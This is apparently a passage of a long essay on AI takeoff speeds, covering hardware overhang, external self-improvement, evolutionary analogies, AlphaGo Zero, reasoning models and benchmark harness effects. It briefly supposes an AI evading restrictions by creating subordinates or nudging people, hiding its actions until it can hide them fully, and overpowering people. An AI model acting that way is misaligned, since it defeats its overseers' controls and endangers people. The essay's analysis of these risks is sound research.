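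Byrnes's interval is short partly because of when he starts measuring it. He counts a new algorithm as impressive only once it does something that language models can't, so the better language models get, the later the interval starts and the less progress it has to cover. This makes a short interval more believable, but it also means that the world would already have very capable AI when the interval began. Byrnes also doesn't defend two of his main premises in the essay: that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that the new algorithm will need little hardware. Someone who doubts both has much less reason to expect the sudden takeoff he describes.

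### Many copies at once

People can copy an AI system once it exists, whereas each new human expert takes decades to train. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, gave this as one reason to expect rapid progress after human-level AI. Another was that software can run faster on faster hardware. If people build fast enough computers before they find the right software, the first human-level AI may be able to run at far more than human speed straight away. People call this spare computing power a hardware overhang.

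The cluster that trains an AI system could run many copies of it as soon as training ends. As a rough example, suppose a cluster trains a system with 10²⁷ operations over 100 days, or about 1.16 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to work at human speed, the cluster can run about 116,000 copies. If a copy needs only 10¹⁴, it can run about 1.16 million. Both figures assume that the cluster runs copies as efficiently as it trained the original and has enough memory for them all. In one day, 116,000 copies would do as many hours of work as one copy would in 317 years. This gain happens only once, because a full cluster needs more hardware or more efficient software to run more copies.

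Several AI researchers and commentators had argued that hardware more powerful than the human brain will become cheap, that human-level software will probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examine this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. Critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software.

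Sandberg (2010) argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that the sharpness of a takeoff depends on how much spare hardware exists when the first human-level AI arrives. If the software is hard to create, AI will arrive late, when computers have gone far beyond what one copy needs. Many fast copies can then start at once, making the takeoff very sharp. If the software is easy, AI will arrive early, on hardware close to the most that researchers can afford. With little left over for copies, growth will begin gradually, at about the rate that hardware improves. Sandberg concludes that it seems hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff.

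Modern AI undermines his case for a gradual early takeoff. Developers of large models use far more computing power to train a system than to run one copy of it. Even if training strains their budget, they can therefore still end up with a cluster that could run a very large number of copies. In the calculation above, the overhang exists on the day training ends, so nobody has to wait years for hardware to improve.

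The overhang could also extend beyond the developer's own machines. In an example from an online discussion, a brain-inspired AI system appears in 2030 on hardware that costs $100 million and can run ten copies. A government that spent $100 billion could get a thousand times as much hardware, enough for 10,000 copies. But it would have to build the machines or rent them from their current users, so this part of the gain would arrive more slowly, and the added demand would push up prices.

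How much the copies achieve depends on how well their work can be divided. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten, because the crucial insights are rare and experiments take time. But if AI arrives late because adding people can't speed up research, then adding AI researchers shouldn't speed it up much either, which is a problem for his own argument. Running fewer copies at higher speed would help with long chains of reasoning, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

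Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula that can be used to roughly estimate this limit. In the formula, AI software progress depends on research labour and computing power, and more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. Let L be research labour as a multiple of today's amount, with computing power held fixed. If the two inputs have equal weight and the parameter for how easily they replace each other is −0.2, progress speeds up by a factor of (½L^−0.2 + ½)^−5.

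| Research labour, compared with today | Speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 100,000 times | 20 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times |

The equal weights are an assumption, but the limit they give is close to Forethought's figure of about 30. On these numbers, nearly all of the extra labour is wasted, yet a twentyfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into six months. The formula is open to doubt, because it implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up research much more than that. It also applies only to AI research, and many other kinds of work, such as answering a million separate customer enquiries, are much easier to divide.

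### Gains from outside the system

In 2015 the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an AI can improve itself without modifying itself. The easiest way is to create a subordinate agent and transfer its own resources and abilities to it. An AI can also change the process around it. For example, if it isn't allowed to experiment on people, it might give them advice that leads to more natural experiments. Armstrong compared this to someone who wants to get to work faster and arranges to work from home instead of training to run faster. He concluded that preventing an AI from modifying itself is not an effective safety measure.

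These gains all count towards effective capability. A reader of Armstrong's note gave the example of learning to look up answers with a search engine. People have also improved language models' performance by changing their prompts and tools.

Many modest gains of this kind could combine into a large one. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes around 30 sublevels at which an AI might improve, from its hardware to its main algorithm. Returns diminish at each level, but gains at different levels may multiply. The paper concludes that general AI could reach at least mild superintelligence without recursive self-improvement. Thirty separate gains of 10% would multiply to about 17-fold, and thirty gains of 25% to about 800-fold. Some of these levels involve changes to the system's own design, so the total without self-modification would be smaller. The gains also multiply only if they are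 independent. Faster hardware and more efficient code may both relieve the same bottleneck, after which something else limits the system.

It is also hard to say where self-modification begins. An AI that designs a better successor and hands everything over to it has arguably modified itself indirectly, and if the successor does the same, the result is repeated self-improvement. One suggestion is that an AI that invents a new way of thinking has modified itself if it decides to rely on the new method, but not if it accepts the method's conclusions only with independent justification. In practice an AI might gradually stop checking the conclusions, because checking every one would use up much of the time that the method saved.

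In a discussion on *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, one contributor notes that such an agent may still improve, depending on the character of the tools it builds. What the agent knows about its own design also limits it. A reader of Armstrong's note argued that an AI couldn't create a strong subordinate without access to its own source code or the basic principles behind it. That would hold only if no similar code existed anywhere else.

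Human progress so far has been external in this way. LessWrong's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* claims that without changes to our brains, we would eventually reach a limit where a new discovery required more knowledge than anyone could gain in a lifetime. An AI could postpone that limit, since it doesn't have a human lifespan and its copies could share what they learn. But human progress also suggests that external gains can be slow. An AI can rent spare computing power in minutes, but a new chip factory takes years to build. External gains would therefore cause a sudden jump only if most of what the system needed already existed and was easy to get.

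### A slightly worse version

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a general reason to doubt all of these jumps. It is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something, so if many people are trying to make it and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will probably make that version first. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would itself transform the world. He therefore expects world output to double over a complete four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year.

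On this view, systems that are 97% reliable per step will be in use before any reach 99%, and crude brain-like algorithms will be in commercial use before good ones exist. In the copying example, the cluster's owners would probably already be running thousands of copies of the previous, slightly worse model, so they would gain only the difference in capability between those copies and the new ones.

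In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version usually exists first, but disputed that its effects are only slightly smaller. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 crucial insights doesn't necessarily have 95% of the later system's intelligence. Fermi's team had an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before they had a critical one, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

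Yudkowsky also argued that useful AI might have little effect on the economy before a takeoff. If regulators are the main obstacle to a new vaccine, designing it in an hour rather than a day does little to get it to patients sooner. This is a good reply to Christiano's prediction about world output, since AI could become very capable while growth stayed ordinary. It is a weaker reply to his broader argument, because people would still see AI designing vaccines in an hour.

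Both sides can cite the history of technology as evidence. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. They had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so the proportion is a poor guide to technology in general. One reader tried to correct for this and estimated a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the figure for AI might be as low as 5%, partly because people have worked on AI for 60 years and may already have found the easy advances.

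One of the ten was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but none could fly far enough to cross. When one could, it was much faster than any ship, so the record crossing time fell abruptly. Slightly worse aeroplanes existed first, as Christiano's argument predicts, but they were useless for this purpose. Yudkowsky's argument requires a similar threshold for general ability in AI, and this example doesn't show that there is one.

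Christiano's argument depends on many people trying and on the worse version being nearly as useful. The first condition clearly holds for AI, which attracts enormous investment. Greenblatt regards that investment as evidence for a gradual takeoff, because the gradual view predicted it and Yudkowsky's did not. But he thinks it should only shift the odds by about a factor of two, so someone who was 90% confident in a sudden takeoff should now be about 82% confident. The investment is even weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects a small group to find the dangerous algorithm while working on something that most of the industry ignores.

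Byrnes considers the objection that extra copies and higher speed could arrive before human-level AI and make up for some other weakness, which would smooth out the jump. He replies that this would require some other obstacle that is slow to remove and holds back superintelligence without preventing impressive earlier results. He can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests inefficient algorithms. The first brain-like systems might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while.

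Byrnes agrees with Christiano that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. They disagree about how long the worse version will be around and whether it will do enough in that time for people to notice. Christiano expects years in which AI visibly transforms the economy, while Byrnes expects the worse version to attract little attention outside its research field until superintelligence is at most 30 person-years of work away.

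## Does human evolution show that a small change can have a large effect?

The example that people cite most often for a sudden jump in intelligence is our own species. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, and the two lineages split only six or seven million years ago. Yet chimpanzees live wild in a few parts of Africa, while people have spread over the whole planet and gone to the Moon. Nobody redesigned a brain to make this happen. (We don't descend from chimpanzees, but the debate treats them as a stand-in for the ancestor we share.)

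### An exception to the curve

The author of *The Curve of Capability* accepted these facts and still concluded that AI would not take off suddenly. The post begins with computer memory. In the late 1980s the author added half a megabyte to a home computer, and some twenty years later added 2,048 megabytes to a newer one. The later upgrade was about four thousand times larger but felt much the same, because each one doubled what the machine had. The author took this as a general rule, in which capability rises by a constant amount whenever resources double:

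C = a + b log₂ R

Here C is capability, R is resources, and b is the gain from one doubling. The author applied the rule to effort as well as hardware. For example, a programmer can write a much better program in two years than in one, but one extra day makes little difference. The author also saw the rule in animals, from worms with hundreds of neurons to vertebrates with billions.

By this rule, tripling brain size counts as about 1.6 doublings, so our ancestors should have become modestly more capable. Instead they went from almost no symbolic thought to language and mathematics. The author attributed this to a lopsided ancestral brain. Chimpanzees see, move and manage their social lives better than any machine of 2010 could, but even those trained in sign language parse sentences worse than a 1980s text adventure game. Once evolution added the missing ability to handle symbols, everything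 else in the brain became far more useful.

The author didn't expect this to happen again with AI, because engineers hadn't neglected any ability long enough to leave such a gap. Engineers also copy one another's ideas, whereas genes rarely cross between species. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about copying in 2008. Hanson noted that a useful brain mutation could spread only as humans spread, while human inventions also spread by imitation. Yudkowsky replied that a person can't install an AI's improved algorithm in their own head. Hanson then asked why other AIs couldn't use it.

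Two of the author's examples fit the argument less well than the rest. In the 1990s the strongest Go programs relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some didn't improve at all with more computing power. Playing strength rose steadily with each doubling of computing power only after programmers adopted a new search method. The curve therefore describes what happens once someone has a method that can use the resources, and is little help in predicting what happens when someone finds one.

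The other example is the atomic bomb. Nuclear explosives hold about a million times as much energy as the same weight of chemical explosives, but the author denied that this produced a comparable jump in destruction. Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima run from 90,000 to 166,000, and the firebombing of Tokyo killed over 100,000. But a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima, so comparing death tolls leaves out how much more destruction one aircraft could cause.

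The claim that nobody had neglected anything important is also doubtful. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, but nearly all advanced AI is now built on them.

The author's explanation can also support the opposite conclusion. If a lopsided system can improve hugely when it gains the one thing it lacks, a fast takeoff needs only one more lopsided system. The commenter who argued for a one-off gain reasoned this way, and named fast hardware as the thing human minds lack. Both sides accept that filling a gap can have a huge effect, but they disagree about whether AI has any such gap left.

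We can't learn from the human case how common these gaps are, because any species able to discuss the question must already have made the jump, however unlikely it was. Similarly, the post tentatively suggests that most conscious observers should expect to live in a universe where the jump happened exactly once.

### Better brains

Yudkowsky treats human evolution as evidence about intelligence in general. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky notes that human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet they can also build nuclear plants, which no ancestor needed to do. Since chimpanzees share most of our genes, he infers that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can open up a huge range of new abilities.

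Brain size alone doesn't explain why human evolution had such a large effect. Alexander points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, so either the second crossed a threshold or the brain's organisation changed as well. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky credits better "software" with most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. On this account, brains kept growing because better wiring had made extra tissue useful enough to justify the large amount of energy it uses.

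For AI, this would mean that most increases in size bring ordinary improvements, but one increase, or one change of design, brings far more. The language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) as GPT-2. In Alexander's version of Yudkowsky's argument, developers might repeat that step several times with modest results, then repeat it once more and get an AI that can conquer the world. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* objects that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using so much of it that they would have no cheap increase left to make. This is a good argument against a jump from hardware, but it doesn't rule out a jump from better software.

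The change in our ancestors may not have been small, either. In Yudkowsky's cascade, modelling other minds eventually led to language, politics and stronger selection for outwitting rivals. The economist Arthur Robson, quoted in Econlib (2005), noted that human mortality also seems to have fallen substantially as brains grew over the last two million years. If our ancestors had kept dying at chimpanzee rates, hunter-gatherers could never have recovered the resources they put into raising their slow-growing children.

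So the "small change" includes a larger brain, new wiring, a longer life and a different social world. It can still count as one jump, but it is much weaker evidence that a single new algorithm could cause a similar jump in AI.

### Accumulated culture

In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations, and he doubts that individual brainpower explains our success. In *What Makes Us Smart* (2023), he and Muthukrishna criticise psychologists and neuroscientists for believing in a "myth of the heroic brain", in which innovation comes from exceptional individuals.

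Some of the evidence comes from tests that compare people with chimpanzees. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, describes a task in which ten digits flash briefly on a screen and the player must recall their order. A trained chimpanzee often does better than a person. Chimpanzees can also find the best strategy in a simple guessing game faster than people do. Henrich also relies on tests in which small children and chimpanzees do about equally well at most tasks, and the children are far ahead only at learning from others.

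These results count against the idea that people are better than chimpanzees at every kind of thinking, but they don't rule out an inborn human advantage. Training may explain some of the chimpanzee's success with the digits, and a small child's brain still has years of growth ahead. Adults beat chimpanzees at many of the tasks, but they have spent decades absorbing culture, so we can't tell from their scores how much of their advantage comes from their brains and how much from culture.

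Evidence from outside the laboratory is more persuasive. In 1854 Isaac Strain led an American expedition into the rainforest of Darien, in Panama, where the Cuna people had lived well for centuries. His men were motivated, cooperative and amply supplied at the start, but they could not feed themselves once their supplies ran out. They had the same kind of brains as the Cuna and lacked only their knowledge. Traditional Inuit footwear combined three different stockings and two different boots. Each was hard to make, and some were of little use without the others. The full set almost certainly took many people and many generations to develop.

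Culture can also explain how a small biological change had such a large effect. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately skills pass from one individual to the next. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill reaches an average of 1/(1 − p) individuals, including its inventor, before someone gets it wrong.

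| Chance of copying correctly | Average number of individuals in the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 55% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising copying accuracy by five percentage points hardly matters for a species that copies badly, but it can double the length of a chain of successful copies for one that already copies well. A slight improvement in memory or attention could therefore have made culture far more valuable without making any individual much cleverer.

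No one knows for sure what change made this possible. Stewart-Williams's *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* lists language, teaching, trade, imitation and a sense of what others are thinking among the candidates. The change must have involved the brain in some way, because chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to talk. In Henrich's account, more know-how favoured people with bigger brains who were better at learning from others, and they in turn built up more know-how. If he is right, the human case doesn't fit the one-jump view well, because it involved a loop that repeated many times.

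If culture caused most of the human jump in capability, AI may already have had its equivalent. Our distant ancestors had little knowledge worth passing on and could barely pass it on, and each problem made the other harder to overcome. Language models don't have this problem because they learn from an enormous store of human writing from the start. That store will grow at roughly its usual pace until AI contributes much of it.

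In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that human evolution is a very poor guide to what AI training will produce. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's general ability.) Evolution makes a small change to the genome, then an animal learns from scratch during its life, and most of what it learned is lost when it dies. Progress in such a system is bound to leap once each generation can build on what the last one learned, but developers don't train AI this way.

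I think this is the best reason to expect no second leap of the same kind, but it has an important gap. People created their culture with nobody to teach them, whereas language models started with ours. An AI that could add to human knowledge without help might still make a leap that earlier AIs had not, especially if its copies could share every discovery exactly. An AI with no lasting memory is in much the same position as an animal without culture.

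Human-level AI could arrive suddenly and still never surpass us as far as we surpass chimpanzees. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that some steps can happen only once. Biologists went from not understanding evolution to having a detailed account of it, and no later refinement can match that change. Vinding also quotes Hanson, who rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, because we already understand a good deal about how minds work. This makes it less likely that AI will have thoughts we could never follow. But an AI could overpower people using ideas we already understand, if it applied them faster and on a larger scale.

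### What evolution selected for

Christiano accepts that simple changes could have made chimpanzees far better at technology. He argues that evolution didn't make those changes because chimpanzees had little use for them. A chimpanzee's survival doesn't depend on science, and an individual gains little by passing knowledge to the next generation, even if its group would gain enormously. Natural selection can't favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. When conditions changed and these skills became useful to individuals, several easy improvements were available at once.

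AI companies, unlike evolution, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find simple improvements early, while the effect is still modest. AI Impacts adds that if evolution had been selecting for human-like success, it would probably have produced animals that had chimpanzee-sized brains and were like us but somewhat less capable.

Ngo accepts that this is plausible but doubts both halves of the argument. He considers three reasons why other animals never developed a rich culture. Cultural skills may not be much use to an animal without better general and social abilities (40%), selection may not have favoured them directly (45%), or they may have been too complex to evolve (15%). Only the second reason fits Christiano's argument well, and Ngo has some doubt about that one too. Chimpanzees help one another, even though this also disadvantages the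 individual and benefits others, so selection can sometimes favour such behaviour, perhaps starting within families.

Ngo is more doubtful that AI developers will keep finding every simple but powerful improvement, and gives this a 30% chance. Developers choose what to reward and let training shape most of the neural network, often without understanding the result. They may reward whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, in which case they could miss something important for much the same reason that evolution did. Ngo also gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. By these estimates, Christiano's whole argument has a 15% chance of being right if the two are independent. Ngo describes his numbers as very rough, and says that the exercise moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

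The 50% looks too low to me. One reader of Ngo's essay pointed out that humans evolved somehow, so simple changes probably did exist. The important question is whether AI developers will overlook similar changes. Unlike evolution, developers already know that human intelligence is possible and can look for whatever their systems lack, which is a large advantage.

Ngo raises another point that supports Christiano's view. People can make up for an AI's weaknesses, so it can be valuable at work long before it can do a whole job alone, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. AI could therefore become steadily more useful even if it still lacked an important ability. But this steady improvement could hide a jump in what AI can do without people, because nobody would see how much it relied on their help until it no longer needed it.

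Yudkowsky accepts that selecting for general ability should change the path of AI progress somewhat. He denies that this makes progress gradual, because human evolution shows that some designs gain many abilities at once, and AI developers could come across such a design too. Alexander concluded from the exchange that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight. I agree that it is weak evidence about how likely a jump is, but it still shows that one is possible.

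### How long it took

The human transition was fast only by the standards of evolution. It took roughly seven million years, with many intermediate stages, after complex animals had already existed for about 500 million. *Homo erectus* probably had some language and spread through much of the Old World, but never dominated it as we do. Modern humans have existed for around 300,000 years and lived by foraging for nearly all of that time. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and most of what makes our achievements look so different from a chimpanzee's came even later, without a comparable change in our brains.

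Culture takes time to build up even when the change that allows it is sudden. Suppose a group invents one new skill per generation and has a 90% chance of passing on each old one. Its total levels off at ten skills. If that chance suddenly rises to 99%, the group will eventually have a hundred, but after a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, it will have only 67.

Alexander tries converting the human transition into AI time. Seven million years is 1.4% of 500 million, and 1.4% of the roughly seventy years since AI research began is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and converting by generations instead gives very different answers. Seven million years is about 280,000 human generations. If one generation corresponds to a six-month training run, the transition would take AI 140,000 years. If it corresponds to a one-second step within a training run, the transition would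 take just over three days.

Biology gives us no basis for choosing a conversion. The speed of an AI transition depends on how long developers need to find the right change, train a system with it and put that system to work. An AI that made a similar leap would also start with the libraries, factories and computers that people have already built, whereas our ancestors had to invent almost everything they used, from writing to steel.

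## Has AI progress contained jumps of this kind?

Evolution gives only a rough idea of how fast a jump in AI could happen. AI's own history is more direct evidence, because we usually know when a system appeared, what its developers had changed and how it scored. The strongest evidence for the one-jump view would be cases where a single change had a large effect on many kinds of task.

### AlphaGo Zero

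In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, defeated the European Go champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Nineteen months after the Lee match, DeepMind announced a program trained without any human games. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), earlier versions had begun by imitating 100,000 games played by strong amateurs.

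*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. For each position, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaGo Zero plays a whole game against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

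After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero played the match on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

The four TPUs only ran the match, and training needed far more hardware. Each move in the training games took about 0.4 seconds of search. If a game lasts 200 moves, 4.9 million games take about 12 years of searching, so to finish in three days the program must have played roughly 1,500 games at a time. It could learn that quickly because Go is easy to practise in parallel.

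The score of 100–0 also exaggerates the advance over DeepMind's best earlier program. DeepMind already had a stronger version, Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat Master by 89 games to 11. The version that beat Lee had an Elo rating of 3,739, compared with 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for the larger AlphaGo Zero. More than three-quarters of that improvement therefore came with Master, which used the same network design as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games.

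So most of the gain came from the design, and less from no longer training on human games. Silver and colleagues credit two changes to the network with about 600 Elo points each. One was to use a type of network that is easier to train when it has many layers, and the other was to combine two separate networks into one. Elo is logarithmic, as Ord noted, so 600 points multiply the odds of winning by about 32, and the two changes together multiply them by about 1,000. These small changes to the design had a very large effect, at least in Go.

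### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took the result as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. As he remembered it, Hanson had doubted that "architecture", the basic design of a mind, mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components. But AlphaGo Zero played better without using centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected many companies to develop AI components and sell them to one another, which would stop one laboratory from getting far ahead, but AlphaGo Zero was simple enough for one laboratory to build.

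Yudkowsky also emphasised that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human player. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo, and would have lost money betting against such rapid gains. Most of his case in 2008 had been about self-improvement, but he now concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", which brought him closer to the one-jump view.

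Hanson replied that success in one game is weak evidence about general intelligence. Go has a few exact rules, and a computer can simulate it perfectly. A simple method might do well at Go and still need a great deal of specific knowledge in medicine or business. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people needed centuries to learn to play it well, and asked why an AI should be much slower to absorb knowledge about everything else.

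The method worked beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) given only the rules. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, with 5,000 TPUs generating the games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network could play only one.

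Later progress only partly supported Yudkowsky's view. Large language models use one basic design for a very wide range of tasks, which is evidence against Hanson's picture of many specialised components. But they first learn from human writing, so accumulated human knowledge turned out to matter a lot outside board games.

AlphaGo Zero's progress can also be counted as either one improvement or many. The program became strong by repeating the same training loop millions of times. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a cycle but not recursion, because the program never changed how it learned. Human researchers improved the learning method, and the program then used it to practise. A single change of method can therefore start a long series of gains without any AI designing another AI, though the gains stop when there is little left to learn.

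### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They are a better test of the one-jump view than AlphaGo Zero because people use language models for many kinds of work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, so a sudden rise can't come from an assumption about how fast progress should be. These are some of the models that set a record on the index:

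| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by 3.8 points in the first 15 months and by 12.7 points in the next six. Part of this apparent jump comes from starting the series at GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead when it came out, so the next few models seem to make little progress. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, while Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 120.8 to 130.1.

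A fairer estimate comes from the two straight lines that Epoch fitted to the record-setting models, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals around nine months of progress at the old rate. That is less than half the two-year advance that Greenblatt thought plausible but unlikely, and it caused no obvious takeoff.

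The change in speed mattered more than the initial step. Epoch's lines rise by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. By June 2026, the line for reasoning models had reached 162, while the line for non-reasoning models would have reached about 143.7 if it had continued. The initial step accounts for about a quarter of that 18-point difference, and 21 months of faster progress account for the rest.

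Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this pattern more carefully. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each one predicted the following six months. The curves included steady growth, exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity on a definite date. They applied the test to four measures:

- the Epoch index itself;
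- the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
- WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

On the first three measures, a separate line for reasoning models fit best overall, with a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

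The gain was therefore broad but perhaps not fully general. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can reward a model for each correct answer and repeat this many times, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to score.

It is also hard to say exactly what the one change was. Epoch's researchers point out that, in the same few months, developers started letting models use more computing power when answering, using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and training models to write out their reasoning.

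Reasoning models probably caused much of the acceleration, but something else seems to have contributed. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a similar one in METR's measure to October. Non-reasoning models were also improving faster. Their best score rose from 128.8 to 137.6 between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year.

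A new training method brought a sudden gain without any AI redesigning itself, so sceptics can't say that such gains never happen. But the gain was too small to be a takeoff. It also isn't a good example of a one-off gain, because progress from September 2024 to June 2026 followed a straight line that was steeper than the old one. AI may have helped to keep it steep by speeding up AI research. METR estimated that this research was going about 1.9 times as fast inside Anthropic by late 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

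### The same model with a better memory

In September 2026, one model got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with a person.

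ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends its moves back. Without retraining, the model scored 99.9% with a second harness, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The two harnesses differed in what the model could carry forward from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The second also keeps the model's private reasoning, and it condenses the record when it gets too long so that the model can still use its earlier work.

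OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves nearly tripled the score.

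| Model | Set of games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and record condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Semi-private | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 96.7% with a good memory even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but the amount of reasoning made a large difference when its memory was poor.

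This is the clearest case of one weak part holding back an otherwise capable system. Better memory wasn't enough by itself, though. OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, while Astra's was close to perfect. The comparison is rough because the sets of games differ, but better memory seems to help more when a model can make good use of what it remembers.

The case is much weaker as evidence of a jump in the real world. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so its customers didn't suddenly get a better model when ARC Prize changed harness. The 37-point difference measures how much lower Astra scores when its memory is poor, and shouldn't be counted as progress made in one day.

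News coverage made the jump look even bigger. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many articles, including one from TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large gain between two models released about two months apart.

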